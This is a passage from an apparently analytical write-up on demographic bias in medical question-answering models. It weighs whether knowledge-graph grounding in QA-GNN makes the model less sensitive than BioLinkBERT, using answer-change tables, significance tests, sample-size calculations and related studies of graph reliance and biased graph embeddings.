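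With the label "Black", QA-GNN also lost four right answers and gained none. It was therefore sensitive to both ethnic labels but no less accurate for Black patients than for White ones. With "African-American", it gained three right answers and lost four, so its accuracy was 39%.

BioLinkBERT's accuracy was less affected. It stayed at 40% for male, female, White and heterosexual patients and rose to 41% for bisexual patients. It fell most for Asian patients, to 36%, with six right answers lost and two gained. Shaier and colleagues report a three-point fall because they compare the 36% with BioLinkBERT's 39% on the original vignettes.

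The table adds up the changes for all ten single attributes. The last column shows what would happen if a model with 40% accuracy changed answers at random, with right and wrong answers equally likely to change and each of the three other options equally likely to be the new answer.

| Type of change | QA-GNN | BioLinkBERT | Random switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong | 35 (45%) | 28 (36%) | 40% |
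| Wrong to wrong | 28 (36%) | 30 (39%) | 40% |
| Wrong to right | 15 (19%) | 19 (25%) | 20% |

QA-GNN lost a net 20 right answers and BioLinkBERT a net nine. Both models' answer changes were fairly close to random switching, which lowers accuracy because changing a right answer always makes it wrong, while changing a wrong answer often leaves it wrong. So the losses alone don't show that either model was applying a medical stereotype.

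The difference between the models looks much larger when sex and ethnicity are combined. QA-GNN's accuracy fell for all ten combinations, to between 34% and 38%, and was lowest for African-American women. BioLinkBERT's accuracy stayed between 39% and 41% for eight of them, but was 37% for African-American men and 36% for African-American women. QA-GNN averaged 35.8% and BioLinkBERT 39.4%.

When the same patients have names, QA-GNN becomes the more accurate model, averaging 39.0% to BioLinkBERT's 37.4%. Its accuracy for African-American women rises from 34% to 39.1%, even though its answer-change rate for them also rises, from 10% to 15%. A stable bias against them should not nearly disappear when the patient is given a name. The accuracy results therefore don't establish that either model is more harmful to a particular group than the other model is.

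All these comparisons also use the same set of neutral answers, so if QA-GNN got a few neutral questions right by luck, its accuracy would appear to fall after many different edits. This may help explain why QA-GNN scored below its neutral accuracy for 24 of the 26 edits without names.

### An encoder trained on general English

The researchers also replaced BioLinkBERT's encoder with one trained on general English text and kept the rest of its question-answering code. Like BioLinkBERT, this third model had no graph, so comparing the two shows how much the encoder alone can affect the results.

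The general-English model changed 17% of its answers when the patient was changed to male and 16% when the patient was changed to female, compared with 6% each time for BioLinkBERT. The general-English model was also more sensitive to every combination of sex and ethnicity, changing 11.8% of its answers on average, compared with 7.2% for BioLinkBERT. The researchers had expected a general encoder to do worse, since medical text contains less irrelevant information about people.

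Medical training did not help with every attribute, however. For homosexual men, the general-English model changed 6% of its answers, while BioLinkBERT changed 23%. For homosexual women, the rates were 11% and 23%. This fits the idea that BioLinkBERT learned some associations with sexual orientation from medical abstracts, although it doesn't show what those associations are.

The 17-point difference for homosexual men is larger than any gap between the grounded model, QA-GNN, and the text-based model, BioLinkBERT. So changing the encoder can raise or lower sensitivity by more than those gaps, even with no graph involved.

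The general-English model could barely answer the questions, though. It got 25% of the neutral vignettes right, the score expected from guessing, and between 24% and 29% after the various edits. It changed only 2% of its answers when "patient" was reworded to "person", the same as the two medical models. A tendency to change answers after any small edit, which a model close to guessing may have, therefore doesn't explain its high rates for sex. The comparison isn't exact, because the sex edits also changed pronouns throughout the vignette.

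### How the researchers explain the result

Shaier and colleagues argue that their original expectation "still holds" and that models using knowledge graphs have significant potential to be less affected by demographic information. They suggest that QA-GNN remained sensitive because it uses the text as well as the graph. Demographic information can therefore still reach the final representation from which the model chooses an answer.

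That explanation fits QA-GNN's architecture, but the experiment does not test it. The researchers did not remove the graph from QA-GNN, weaken the text's influence or measure how much the graph and the text each contributed to the answers that changed.

Their claim that the expectation still holds is also stronger than their results support. QA-GNN was about as sensitive as BioLinkBERT to single attributes, more sensitive to names and to sex combined with ethnicity, and less sensitive mainly when the vignette combined sex with sexual orientation. The expectation may still be right for a model that depends more on its graph, but the QA-GNN results provide little evidence for it.

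The researchers are more cautious about how far the comparison generalises. They tested only one model of each kind and say that testing more systems could give finer-grained insights. They mainly conclude that medical question-answering models of both kinds change answers for reasons that should not matter. The results support this conclusion much better than they support a ranking of the two.

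## Does that comparison isolate the effect of the graph?

No, because QA-GNN and BioLinkBERT differ in their encoders as well as in whether they use a graph, and either difference could explain a gap between their answer-change rates. A sample of 100 vignettes can also reveal only large gaps.

### Two differences at once

QA-GNN's encoder, SapBERT, was trained on the names of medical concepts, and BioLinkBERT was trained on linked abstracts. Either kind of training could affect how much a word such as "Black" changes the encoder's output.

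Let R(encoder, graph) be a model's answer-change rate. The gap that Shaier and colleagues measured then has two parts:

R(SapBERT, graph) − R(BioLinkBERT, no graph)
= [R(SapBERT, graph) − R(SapBERT, no graph)]
+ [R(SapBERT, no graph) − R(BioLinkBERT, no graph)].

The first bracket is the effect of the graph and the second is the effect of the encoder. The study gives only their sum. For single attributes, the sum averaged 0.1 percentage points. This could mean that neither part matters, or that the graph lowered the rate by five points and SapBERT is five points more sensitive than BioLinkBERT. For names, the sum was four points. The graph's effect could be zero, four points, or more than four points, partly offset by the encoder.

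The team would have needed to test SapBERT without the graph to separate the effects of the two. Yasunaga and colleagues had already trained that version in 2021 to measure how much accuracy the graph adds, but nobody has reported its answers to the edited vignettes.

Changing the encoder can affect accuracy more than adding the graph does. *LinkBERT* (2022), which introduced BioLinkBERT, compares it with PubmedBERT, an encoder with the same architecture trained on the same abstracts without the citation links. On MedQA-USMLE, PubmedBERT scored 38.1% and the base version of BioLinkBERT scored 40.0%, so the citation links added 1.9 points. The graph added 0.8 points to SapBERT. The encoder can affect demographic sensitivity even more, since replacing BioLinkBERT with a general-English encoder changed some answer-change rates by more than ten points.

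The study's parameter counts make the two models look more alike than they are. Shaier and colleagues give 360 million for QA-GNN and 340 million for BioLinkBERT, but they used the base version of BioLinkBERT, which has 110 million. The large version has 340 million. The 360 million figure matches the QA-GNN built on RoBERTa-large for everyday questions, whereas Yasunaga and colleagues released a medical model built on the base version of SapBERT.

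### What 100 vignettes can show

If the 100 vignettes are a random sample of suitable exam questions, a 95% Wilson interval gives a plausible range for the rate on all such questions:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n).

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of vignettes and z is 1.96. The interval is 9% to 23% for QA-GNN's highest rate (15 changes in 100) and 16% to 32% for BioLinkBERT's (23 in 100).

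The overlap between these intervals does not settle whether the models differ, because the intervals do not account for both models having answered the same vignettes. Some vignettes probably have answers that change easily for any model, and comparing the models within each vignette removes that shared variation.

McNemar's test makes this comparison. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a paper on sample sizes in language research, describes it as the standard test for two classifiers on paired data. It uses only the items on which the models differ. If b is the number of vignettes where only BioLinkBERT changed its answer, and c the number where only QA-GNN did, the statistic is

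χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c).

A researcher therefore needs to know whether each model changed its answer for each vignette and edit, but the published tables give only totals. The gap is largest for the edit to homosexual women, where BioLinkBERT changed 23 answers and QA-GNN changed nine. The result of the test depends on how many vignettes had their answers changed by both models. The p-values below come from the exact version of the test, which suits small counts.

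| Both changed | Only BioLinkBERT changed | Only QA-GNN changed | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 9 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 18 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 7 | 16 | 2 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 14 | 0 | 0.0001 |

So this gap would pass the usual 0.05 threshold whatever the overlap. The gap for homosexual men, 23 changes against 11, has a p-value between 0.0005 and 0.058, depending on the overlap. At least one of these differences between the two trained models is hard to dismiss as chance, but the test doesn't show whether the graph caused it.

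### The highest of many rates

The study has 26 demographic edits without names, and the largest of 26 noisy results tends to be an overestimate. Suppose QA-GNN's true rate were 8.4%, its average, for every edit. If the edits were independent, the highest observed rate would still be about 14% on average, so QA-GNN's maximum of 15% is unremarkable. The expected maximum is probably somewhat lower than 14%, because the edits share the same vignettes and are not independent.

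For BioLinkBERT, the same calculation gives an expected maximum of about 15%, but the model reached 23% twice. Its response to mentions of homosexual men and women is therefore probably not due to chance.

Anyone who picks out the largest gap after seeing all 26 should also use a stricter significance threshold. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.0019. The gap for homosexual women meets this threshold only if at least seven of QA-GNN's nine changes fell on vignettes where BioLinkBERT also changed its answer.

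### One rewording as a noise floor

Each model changed two of its 100 answers when "patient" was replaced with "person". The 95% interval for that rate is 0.6% to 7%, so the true rate of change from rewording alone could be higher than several of the demographic rates. For an attribute that changed 6% or 7% of answers, McNemar's test against the rewording gives a p-value above 0.05, however many of the same answers changed in both cases.

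A single rewording also shows how the models react to only one very small, harmless edit. Other harmless edits might change 1% of the answers or 10%, and nobody has measured how much this varies for these two models.

*Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) has stronger controls. Across 47 models, adding an instruction about equity raised the rate at which answers mentioned patient demographics that were not in the question from 0.7% to 33.1%. A nonsense instruction left the rate at 0.7%, and a neutral instruction of the same length had a far smaller effect than the equity one. These controls rule out the possibility that any extra text would have caused the same increase.

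### Weak models and small margins

Both models answered about 40% of the questions correctly, which suggests that they often scored the option they chose only slightly above another. Suppose a model is calibrated, meaning that options to which it gives a 40% probability are right 40% of the time. If it gives its chosen option 40%, the other three share 60%, so at least one has 20% or more. The chosen option's score is then at most ln(0.40 ÷ 0.20) = 0.69 above that option's. If the model gives its choice 87%, the others share 13%, so the margin is at least ln(0.87 ÷ 0.13) = 1.90. An edit of any kind can therefore change the answer with a much smaller shift in the scores at 40% than at 87%.

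The results from Purkayastha and colleagues fit this pattern:

| Model | Accuracy | Answer-change rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 87.1% | 16.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 82.9% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 81.6% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 30.7% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 71.9% | 48.7% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 55.0% | 59.3% |

The correlation between accuracy and answer-change rate is −0.95, but it is based on only six models. The researchers did not test a neutral rewording. They also ran the models at a temperature of 0.7, which makes answers vary randomly between runs, so some answers would have changed without any edit.

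Small margins can't be the whole explanation for QA-GNN and BioLinkBERT, because each kept 98 of its 100 answers after the rewording. Nobody has published the probabilities they assigned to the options, which would show how many answers were chosen by a small margin.

### What survives these objections

Shaier and colleagues' main claim is that both systems change answers they should not. They support it by comparing each model with itself, so the encoder confound does not affect this claim. When the vignette described the patient as "homosexual", QA-GNN changed 15 answers and BioLinkBERT changed 14, while each changed only two for the rewording. Even if no vignette's answer changed under both edits, the p-values would be 0.002 and 0.004, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for the ten single attributes.

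Low accuracy does not excuse the changes either, since a treatment that depends on an irrelevant word is arbitrary even if the model was nearly undecided. Shaier and colleagues are right that two models are enough to show that the problem exists, but because the models have different encoders, comparing them cannot show whether a graph makes the problem better or worse.

### An experiment that would isolate the graph

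A clean experiment would start with one encoder and train three versions of it on the exam questions: one with the real graph, one with a shuffled graph and one with no graph. The shuffled graph would keep the same nodes and the same number of edges at each node but connect the wrong nodes, so it might list metformin as a treatment for a broken wrist. All three versions would use the same training questions and be tuned with equal effort.

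| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Real graph against no graph | The total effect of grounding |
| Real graph against shuffled graph | The effect of correct medical facts |
| Shuffled graph against no graph | The effect of the extra network and its training |

Without the shuffled version, we might credit medical knowledge for a lower answer-change rate that a larger network with any graph would have produced. This concern is realistic. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (2020) trained models with a real graph of everyday knowledge and then replaced it with heavily altered ones, and some of the models kept high accuracy. That experiment altered the graph after training, whereas a model trained on a shuffled graph could also learn to ignore it.

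Each version needs several training runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices made during training. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Yasunaga and colleagues report 67.8% accuracy with the graph and 64.8% without, with spreads of ±2.75 and ±2.37 points. In their README, they describe training on this dataset as unstable and suggest trying several seeds. They give no spread for the medical exam. If accuracy can vary this much between runs, answer-change rates may vary too, and comparing a single run of each version could be misleading.

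Training each of the three versions with five seeds would take 15 runs. QA-GNN took about 20 hours to train on two consumer graphics cards, so all 15 runs would take roughly 300 hours on similar hardware, or less because the version without a graph is simpler.

The vignettes would need several neutral edits as well as the demographic ones. Some should replace a word, some add a word, and some change as much text as a change of sex does. Varying the added words would prevent the medical associations of any one word from determining the floor. The researchers would also rerun the subgraph extraction for every edited vignette.

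The main result would be the difference between the demographic and neutral rates, compared across the three versions. A fourth version, with the edges between the context node and the graph removed, could test Shaier and colleagues' explanation that demographic information leaks from the text into the graph. If this leak matters, removing those edges should lower the rate.

### How many vignettes it would need

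Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the required number of items for a paired comparison of two yes-or-no outcomes:

N = (z_α + z_β)² × σ² ÷ (p_A − p_B)²,

σ² = p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B) − 2ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A)p_B(1 − p_B)).

Here p_A and p_B are the two answer-change rates, and ρ is the correlation between the models' changes across vignettes. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, z_α is 1.96 and z_β is 0.84.

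Suppose grounding lowers the rate from 12% to 8%, and ρ is 0.3. Then σ² = 0.1056 + 0.0736 − 0.0529 = 0.1263, and N = 7.85 × 0.1263 ÷ 0.0016, or about 620 vignettes. Typically, both models would change their answers on 22 of these vignettes, only the text-based model would on 52, and only the grounded model would on 27.

The correlation, ρ, is a guess until someone measures it. The comparison needs 880 vignettes if ρ is zero and 447 if ρ is 0.5. Kotawala also warns against a common shortcut, multiplying the per-group sample size from an unpaired calculator by 1 − ρ. In this example the shortcut gives 306, about half the number needed.

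With 100 vignettes, the chance of detecting this four-point difference is only about 20%. If the starting rate is 8%, a study of that size can reliably detect only gaps of about 11 points or more. Two of the 26 comparisons without names had a gap that large. The many small differences between QA-GNN and BioLinkBERT therefore aren't evidence that the models are equally sensitive.

Testing ten attributes with the Bonferroni correction raises the number of vignettes needed from 620 to about 1,050. Yang and colleagues found 919 suitable MedQA vignettes for their gender test, which is enough for one planned comparison, but testing ten attributes would probably require questions from another exam.

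Subtracting the noise floor adds further variation, which could nearly double the required sample if researchers use only one neutral rewording. Averaging over several would limit the increase. No simple formula covers every combination of seeds and rewordings, so researchers could estimate power by simulation, as *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* recommends. They would generate thousands of artificial datasets with an assumed effect, run the planned test on each and count how often it detects the effect.

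### Pairs of models that already exist

Some of the training has already been done. In the DRAGON paper, Yasunaga and colleagues started with the large version of BioLinkBERT and added a graph in three different ways:

| Model | When it uses a graph | MedQA-USMLE accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT-Large | Never | 44.6% |
| BioLinkBERT-Large + QA-GNN | Exam training and answering | 45.0% |
| BioLinkBERT-Large + GreaseLM | Exam training and answering | 45.1% |
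| DRAGON | General training, exam training and answering | 47.5% |

The first two rows come closest to the comparison that Shaier and colleagues wanted. Both use the same encoder, and their accuracies differ by only 0.4 points, so a difference in answer-change rates would probably not reflect a difference in accuracy. The comparison still lacks a shuffled-graph control and repeated training runs.

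DRAGON and BioLinkBERT-Large are less well matched. The text-based baseline for everyday questions received as much additional training on the same text as DRAGON did. The DRAGON paper describes no such step for BioLinkBERT-Large, the medical baseline, so DRAGON's answers could differ because of the graph or because of its extra training on PubMed abstracts.

DRAGON can also add noise to a counterfactual test, because it keeps a random 200 nodes when a subgraph has more than 200. The neutral and edited versions of a vignette could receive different facts by chance, so researchers should fix the random choice for both.

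michiyasunaga's *bio-dragon* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers the medical DRAGON for download, and the site also hosts *BioLinkBERT-base*, the smaller encoder from the 2023 study. Both still need training on the exam questions. The code and graph data for QA-GNN are public as well, so a team could build the missing SapBERT comparison without designing a new system.

*BALI* (2025) uses a graph to adjust an encoder during general training, but the finished model answers questions without one. PubmedBERT gained 1.7 points on MedQA this way. Testing it before and after the adjustment would show whether learning from a graph changes demographic sensitivity even when the model answers without the graph.

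*KGRAG-Ex* (2025) used part of the design needed to isolate the graph's effect in newer language models. The researchers kept the model fixed, removed nodes, edges or longer paths from the graph, and recorded whether the output changed. Removing paths had the most influence in 57 of 128 examples from MedMCQA, another medical exam dataset. A test of demographic bias would also have to vary the patient's demographics, which this study did not do.

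Nobody appears to have published a demographic test of any of these matched pairs.

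## Do grounded models rely on the graph enough for it to matter?

On medical exam questions, grounded models probably don't rely on the graph enough for it to matter. QA-GNN's graph adds less than one percentage point of accuracy, and a much larger graph adds no clear benefit for newer language models. But graphs change many answers when they contain facts the model hasn't already learned.

How often the graph changes an answer limits its effect on demographic sensitivity. Take one encoder, with and without a graph. Suppose the two versions disagree on a share d of the neutral vignettes and on a share d′ of the same vignettes with an attribute added. If R is the answer-change rate, then

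|R(graph) − R(no graph)| ≤ d + d′.

This holds because two models that give the same answers to both forms of a vignette either both change their answer between forms or both keep it. Their answer-change rates can differ only because of vignettes they answer differently, so a graph that alters 1% of the answers in each form can raise or lower the rate by at most two percentage points.

### What a gain of ten questions can hide

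Adding QA-GNN's graph to SapBERT raised its accuracy on MedQA-USMLE from 37.2% to 38.0%, or about ten more correct answers on the 1,273 test questions. That gain is the number of right answers gained minus the number lost, so the graph could have changed few answers or many. The two rows below are invented examples that fit the published accuracies.

| Possible case | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong | Answers changed |
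|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph rarely changes the answer | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 (0.8%) |
| Graph often changes the answer | 110 | 100 | 90 | 300 (23.6%) |

The graph could hardly affect demographic sensitivity in the first case, but it could affect it a great deal in the second, even while barely improving accuracy. Nobody has published the two models' answers question by question, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth.

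Even a full list of answers would need a baseline, because training the same model twice changes individual answers. *GNN Is a Counter?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) compared two runs of one of its own graph models on CommonsenseQA, and only 69% of the questions were answered correctly in both runs. If each run scored near the model's average of 74.5%, about 5.5% of the questions were answered correctly only in the first run, and another 5.5% only in the second.

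The gain is also small on other biomedical questions. When Yasunaga and colleagues added QA-GNN to BioLinkBERT-Large, accuracy rose by 0.2 points on BioASQ and fell by 0.1 on PubMedQA, two datasets of questions about biomedical research. Yasunaga and colleagues found a larger gain on CommonsenseQA, where adding QA-GNN to a text-based model raised accuracy from 68.7% to 73.4%.

### A counter that beats QA-GNN

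That larger gain may not require much reasoning over the graph. Wang and colleagues took QA-GNN and two earlier graph models and removed as much of each graph network as they could without losing accuracy. Their pruning method adds random noise to every weight during training and favours more noise, so a weight's noise stays low only if that helps the model answer. It then sets the noisiest weights to zero. QA-GNN scored 73.4% on CommonsenseQA before pruning and 73.6% after.

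In all three models, almost no weights remained in the layers that process the node embeddings, the numbers that represent each entity's name. In QA-GNN, the layer that processes relevance scores could also be removed. The layers that encode the types of nodes and edges kept many more of their weights. The models could apparently work without information about which entities were in the subgraph, as long as they had information about how those entities were connected.

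Because pruning involves training, it shows which parts a model can do without but not whether the original QA-GNN used them. Yasunaga and colleagues measured the original's accuracy on development questions at 76.5% with relevance scores and 75.6% without, so the scores seemed to help. A demographic word could still affect QA-GNN through those scores, even if a pruned version would not need them.

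Wang and colleagues then built a much simpler model, the Graph Soft Counter. A tiny network gives each edge a number between 0 and 1, based only on the relation and the types of the two nodes, such as "question entity" or "answer entity". The model sums these numbers along the edges in two rounds, and the total at the context node becomes the graph score. The model then adds the graph score to a score from the text encoder.

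| Model | Trainable parameters in the graph part | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no graph | none | 68.7% | 64.8% |
| RoBERTa + QA-GNN | 2,845,000 | 73.4% | 67.8% |
| RoBERTa + Graph Soft Counter | 3,000 | 74.5% | 70.3% |

An even cruder version, which counts how often each kind of edge occurs and passes the counts to a small network, scored 74.1% on CommonsenseQA.

A counter has one clear advantage in limiting demographic bias. Its graph score depends on the question's wording only through the nodes that the words match, so if "Black" matches no node, it cannot change the score. The case for grounding assumed a graph computation like this, but QA-GNN does not have one.

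But a model that mostly counts connections could favour an option because many edges lead to it, whether or not those edges bear on the patient. If a patient's name were mistakenly matched to a disease, the extra edges would count just as edges from real symptoms do. Wang and colleagues tested everyday knowledge and elementary science, not medicine, so it is unknown whether the medical QA-GNN also works mainly by counting.

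### Graphs full of false facts

If a model relies on the facts in its graph, false facts should make it worse. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* trains two graph models, RN and MHGRN, with ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. It then freezes the models and either alters every edge in the graph or deletes all but ten. One method uses a program that learns to pick implausible relations while keeping accuracy high. The table gives the results for MHGRN, and those for RN are similar.

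| Graph available to MHGRN | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (text-based model) | 62.0% | 53.4% |
| Original | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Relations swapped between edges | 67.3% | 53.4% |
| Implausible relations, simple rule | 67.6% | 52.2% |
| Edges attached to the wrong nodes | 67.0% | 52.2% |
| All but ten edges deleted | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Implausible relations, learned program | 67.7% | 55.5% |

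On OpenBookQA, MHGRN kept nearly all of its lead over the text-based model after losing almost the entire graph, so the facts in the graph can't explain most of that lead. When the researchers replaced all of the graph network's output with zeros, MHGRN still scored 66.4%, keeping 4.4 points of its six-point lead. Training with a graph may have improved the text encoder, or the two models may have differed in some other way.

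On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the simple alterations eliminated the graph's benefit, and only the learned program preserved part of it. CommonsenseQA draws its questions from ConceptNet's entities and relations, so the graph is likely to contain the link between a question and its answer. That may also be why QA-GNN gained more there than on MedQA, whose questions come from medical exams.

The study's other tests were on music and film recommendations, so it did not cover medicine, and it did not include QA-GNN. The nearest medical evidence comes from *BALI*, where BioLinkBERT-Large learned from a graph during general training and then matched or outperformed QA-GNN and GreaseLM without using a graph when answering.

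### Textbook facts and invented facts

Newer systems usually put facts from a graph into the language model's prompt as text. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) does this with PrimeKG and four OpenAI models. The simple method searches for nodes related to the question and adds the facts around them to the prompt. In the agent method, GPT-4.1 writes database queries for each question and corrects them up to twice if they fail or return nothing. The answering model receives the results.

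| Model | MedQA, no graph | Simple search | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 71.3% | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 91.3% | 92.0% |

The largest change was a loss of 3.4 points, within the margin of error. The agent's queries returned something 82% of the time, so failed searches don't explain the lack of benefit. For a patient with diphtheria, for example, the agent found the right first-line antibiotics. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru conclude that the models already had the information in the graph.

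To test this, they built a graph of fictional drugs and diseases. Without the graph, the four models answered 21% to 23% of four-option questions correctly, about as many as they would by guessing. With it, the same agent method raised their accuracy to between 98.7% and 100%. Another test combined 24 textbook facts and 80 invented ones in a single graph. The models answered every textbook question correctly with or without the graph, but needed it to answer questions about the invented facts.

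A model can also guess a fact correctly without having learned it. The researchers asked about 13 drugs that US regulators approved in 2026, most of them too recently to be in the models' training data. Without the graph, the models still chose the right drug about 84% of the time, often because drug names contain clues, such as the ending "-penem" for a type of antibiotic. They nearly always failed on pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, whose name gives no such clue.

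Both authors have a commercial link to the graph software. They list Samyama email addresses, and *Open Biomedical Knowledge Graphs at Scale* (2026) credits them with the Samyama database they used. *Samyama* (2026) directs readers to an enterprise edition. The MedQA result goes against that commercial interest, which makes it more credible. Their advice to use graphs for private and recent data fits that interest better, and the test with invented facts was easy because every answer was in the graph, so a program that looked up the answers without a language model scored 100%.

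### Questions that models can't answer from memory

A graph also helped two stronger models on tasks closer to medical research. *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* (Bellucci, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes MedCP, which lets a language model query de-identified hospital records and SPOKE, a biomedical knowledge graph with about 45 million nodes. The team wrote 100 research questions and ran each model with and without the graph, always with access to the records. A physician and a bioinformatician scored the answers from 0 to 2. The team also tested the models on 306 multiple-choice questions about genes and diseases, with and without the graph but never with the records.

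| Test | Model | Without graph | With graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions, mean score | GPT-5.5 | 1.05 | 1.27 |
| Research questions, mean score | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| Gene questions, accuracy | GPT-5.5 | 75.2% | 90.2% |
| Gene questions, accuracy | Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 87.6% |

These gains fit with the flat MedQA results because the questions need different knowledge. MedQA tests what doctors learn in medical school, which strong models mostly know already. One gene question asks which of five genes is associated with both opiate dependence and a type of lung cancer. Without the graph, both models chose RBFOX1, which has a large research literature on addiction. The right answer was ADGRV1, and GPT-5.5 found it by querying SPOKE. An earlier project that used SPOKE had released these questions, so the graph was probably well suited to them, as ConceptNet is to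 CommonsenseQA.

The research questions also included tasks where a graph can supply useful information. One was to find which diseases biologically related to multiple sclerosis were most common at the hospital. With SPOKE, the models could take the list of related diseases from the graph, whereas without it they had to choose the diseases themselves.

New facts don't fully explain the improvement. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 1.29 to 1.55 on questions that needed only the hospital records, but not significantly on those that needed both sources. The graders did not know which answers came from runs with the graph, but they could sometimes have worked it out from the queries. With the graph, GPT-5.5 scored lower on 22 questions and Claude Opus 4.8 on 15, often because of badly built queries or mishandled medical terms.

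The net gain on the gene questions understates how many answers the graph changed. With the graph, Claude Opus 4.8 corrected 37 wrong answers and lost 16 right ones, for a net gain of 21. In total, 53 of its answers (17%) switched between right and wrong, as did 74 (24%) of GPT-5.5's. A graph with that much influence could substantially increase or reduce demographic sensitivity.

### Do models follow the facts they receive?

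The tests with invented facts show that models use a graph when they have not learned an answer in training. A demographic error is harder to correct because the model already tends towards an answer, which the graph has to override.

Language models usually follow the text they are given, even when it conflicts with what they learned in training. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of the five models followed a single supplied source at least 94% of the time. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues took questions that compare two treatments, along with summaries of the relevant trials, and replaced one treatment with something else, such as a made-up word, a SIM card or heroin. Nine models mostly accepted the altered evidence. Prompting them to be sceptical raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points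 on average.

Mo and colleagues also found that giving a model evidence concentrated its probability on one answer, which widened that answer's margin over the others. Larger margins make answers more stable, so supplying facts might make a model less sensitive to demographics even when accuracy stays the same. The flat MedQA results therefore do not rule out an effect on bias. But the margins grew just as much when the evidence was absurd, so a stable answer could still be wrong.

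The facts also have to include the ones that lead to the answer. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models on 125 general-knowledge questions and scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how well its words matched the correct answer. When prompts also let the models use their own knowledge, they scored 0.627 with the right facts, 0.299 with no facts and 0.231 with unrelated facts. If the right facts were present, replacing about half of the others with unrelated ones made almost no difference.

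This suggests that a few irrelevant facts, such as those about Alexander disease for a patient named Alexander, may do little harm if the search still finds the important ones. If it misses them, the model may do slightly worse than with no graph. But Canedo chose the facts using the known answers, so the experiment did not include the mistakes of a real search.

Reliance on the graph also varies between models. *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) studied models generating scientific hypotheses. Replacing the real graph with a random one lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on one measure by 0.29, but lowered Mistral-7B's by only 0.008, which was not statistically significant.

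### When a graph can correct a demographic error

Grounding can correct a demographic error only if the graph supplies a deciding fact, meaning one that favours the right option over the others, and the model follows it. The share of errors that it corrects is therefore

share corrected = (share with a deciding fact) × (share of those where the model follows it).

Suppose an added attribute causes a text-based model to answer 8% of vignettes incorrectly. If the graph supplies a deciding fact for 30% of these errors, and the model follows it 90% of the time, grounding corrects 27% of them. The rate of such errors falls to 5.8%, provided the graph causes no new ones.

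The first factor is probably the smaller one. A graph may record that buspirone treats anxiety, but this does not settle the question about the anxious 23-year-old if another option also treats anxiety. Demographic details may also matter most in cases that such facts cannot settle. In McCalla and colleagues' eating-disorder study, for example, the large racial differences appeared in ambiguous cases. A graph that links the same symptoms to both anorexia and depression would leave those cases ambiguous.

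## Can the graph itself carry demographic bias?

Yes, but most measurements of this bias come from graphs about people, such as celebrities and politicians. For graphs of diseases and drugs, the claim is supported mainly by argument. A graph could add bias through wrong or skewed facts, missing facts, nodes that stand for groups of patients, or the calculations that turn its nodes into numbers.

### Biased facts in graphs about people

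Wikidata and Freebase are general-purpose knowledge graphs with nodes for large numbers of real people and edges for facts such as gender and occupation. Fisher, Palfrey and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring social bias in knowledge graph embeddings*, tested whether models trained on these graphs learn to associate occupations with gender. Such a model gives each node and each relation an embedding of 200 numbers, and training adjusts the embeddings until true facts score higher than false ones. The score for the claim that person j has occupation p is

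s = g(e_j, r_occ, e_p),

where e_j and e_p are the embeddings of the person and the occupation, r_occ is the embedding of the relation "has occupation", and g is the scoring function.

Simply comparing a man's scores with a woman's doesn't work well. When the team compared Barack Obama with Michelle Obama, "military commander" came out as one of the 20 most female occupations, although Wikidata listed 1,077 men in it and no women. The result depended too much on other facts about the Obamas.

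The team therefore took one person at a time, nudged the embedding towards "male" and away from "female", and checked which occupations became likelier:

m = g(e_j, r_gender, e_male) − g(e_j, r_gender, e_female),

new e_j = e_j + α × ∂m/∂e_j.

The step size α was 0.01. An occupation's bias score is the rise in its score after the nudge, averaged over everyone in the graph. For Wikidata, the scoring function was g(e_j, r, e_p) = (e_j + r) · e_p, so the nudge adds α(e_male − e_female) to the person's embedding, and the bias score simplifies to

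b_p = α(e_male − e_female) · e_p.

The formula no longer includes the person, so "banker" gains the same amount whichever person the researchers nudge. The association is in the embeddings of the occupation and the two genders.

| Occupation | Nudge towards | Bias score | Men in Wikidata | Women in Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banker | Male | 0.121 | 6,664 | 280 |
| Engineer | Male | 0.103 | 27,333 | 1,124 |
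| Priest | Male | 0.089 | 21,781 | 270 |
| Homekeeper | Female | 0.120 | 1 | 322 |
| Nurse | Female | 0.108 | 212 | 1,896 |

The scores mostly follow the counts, but "banker" has a higher score than "priest" even though priests are more heavily male. The team found similar patterns in Freebase, and for ethnicity, religion and nationality as well as gender.

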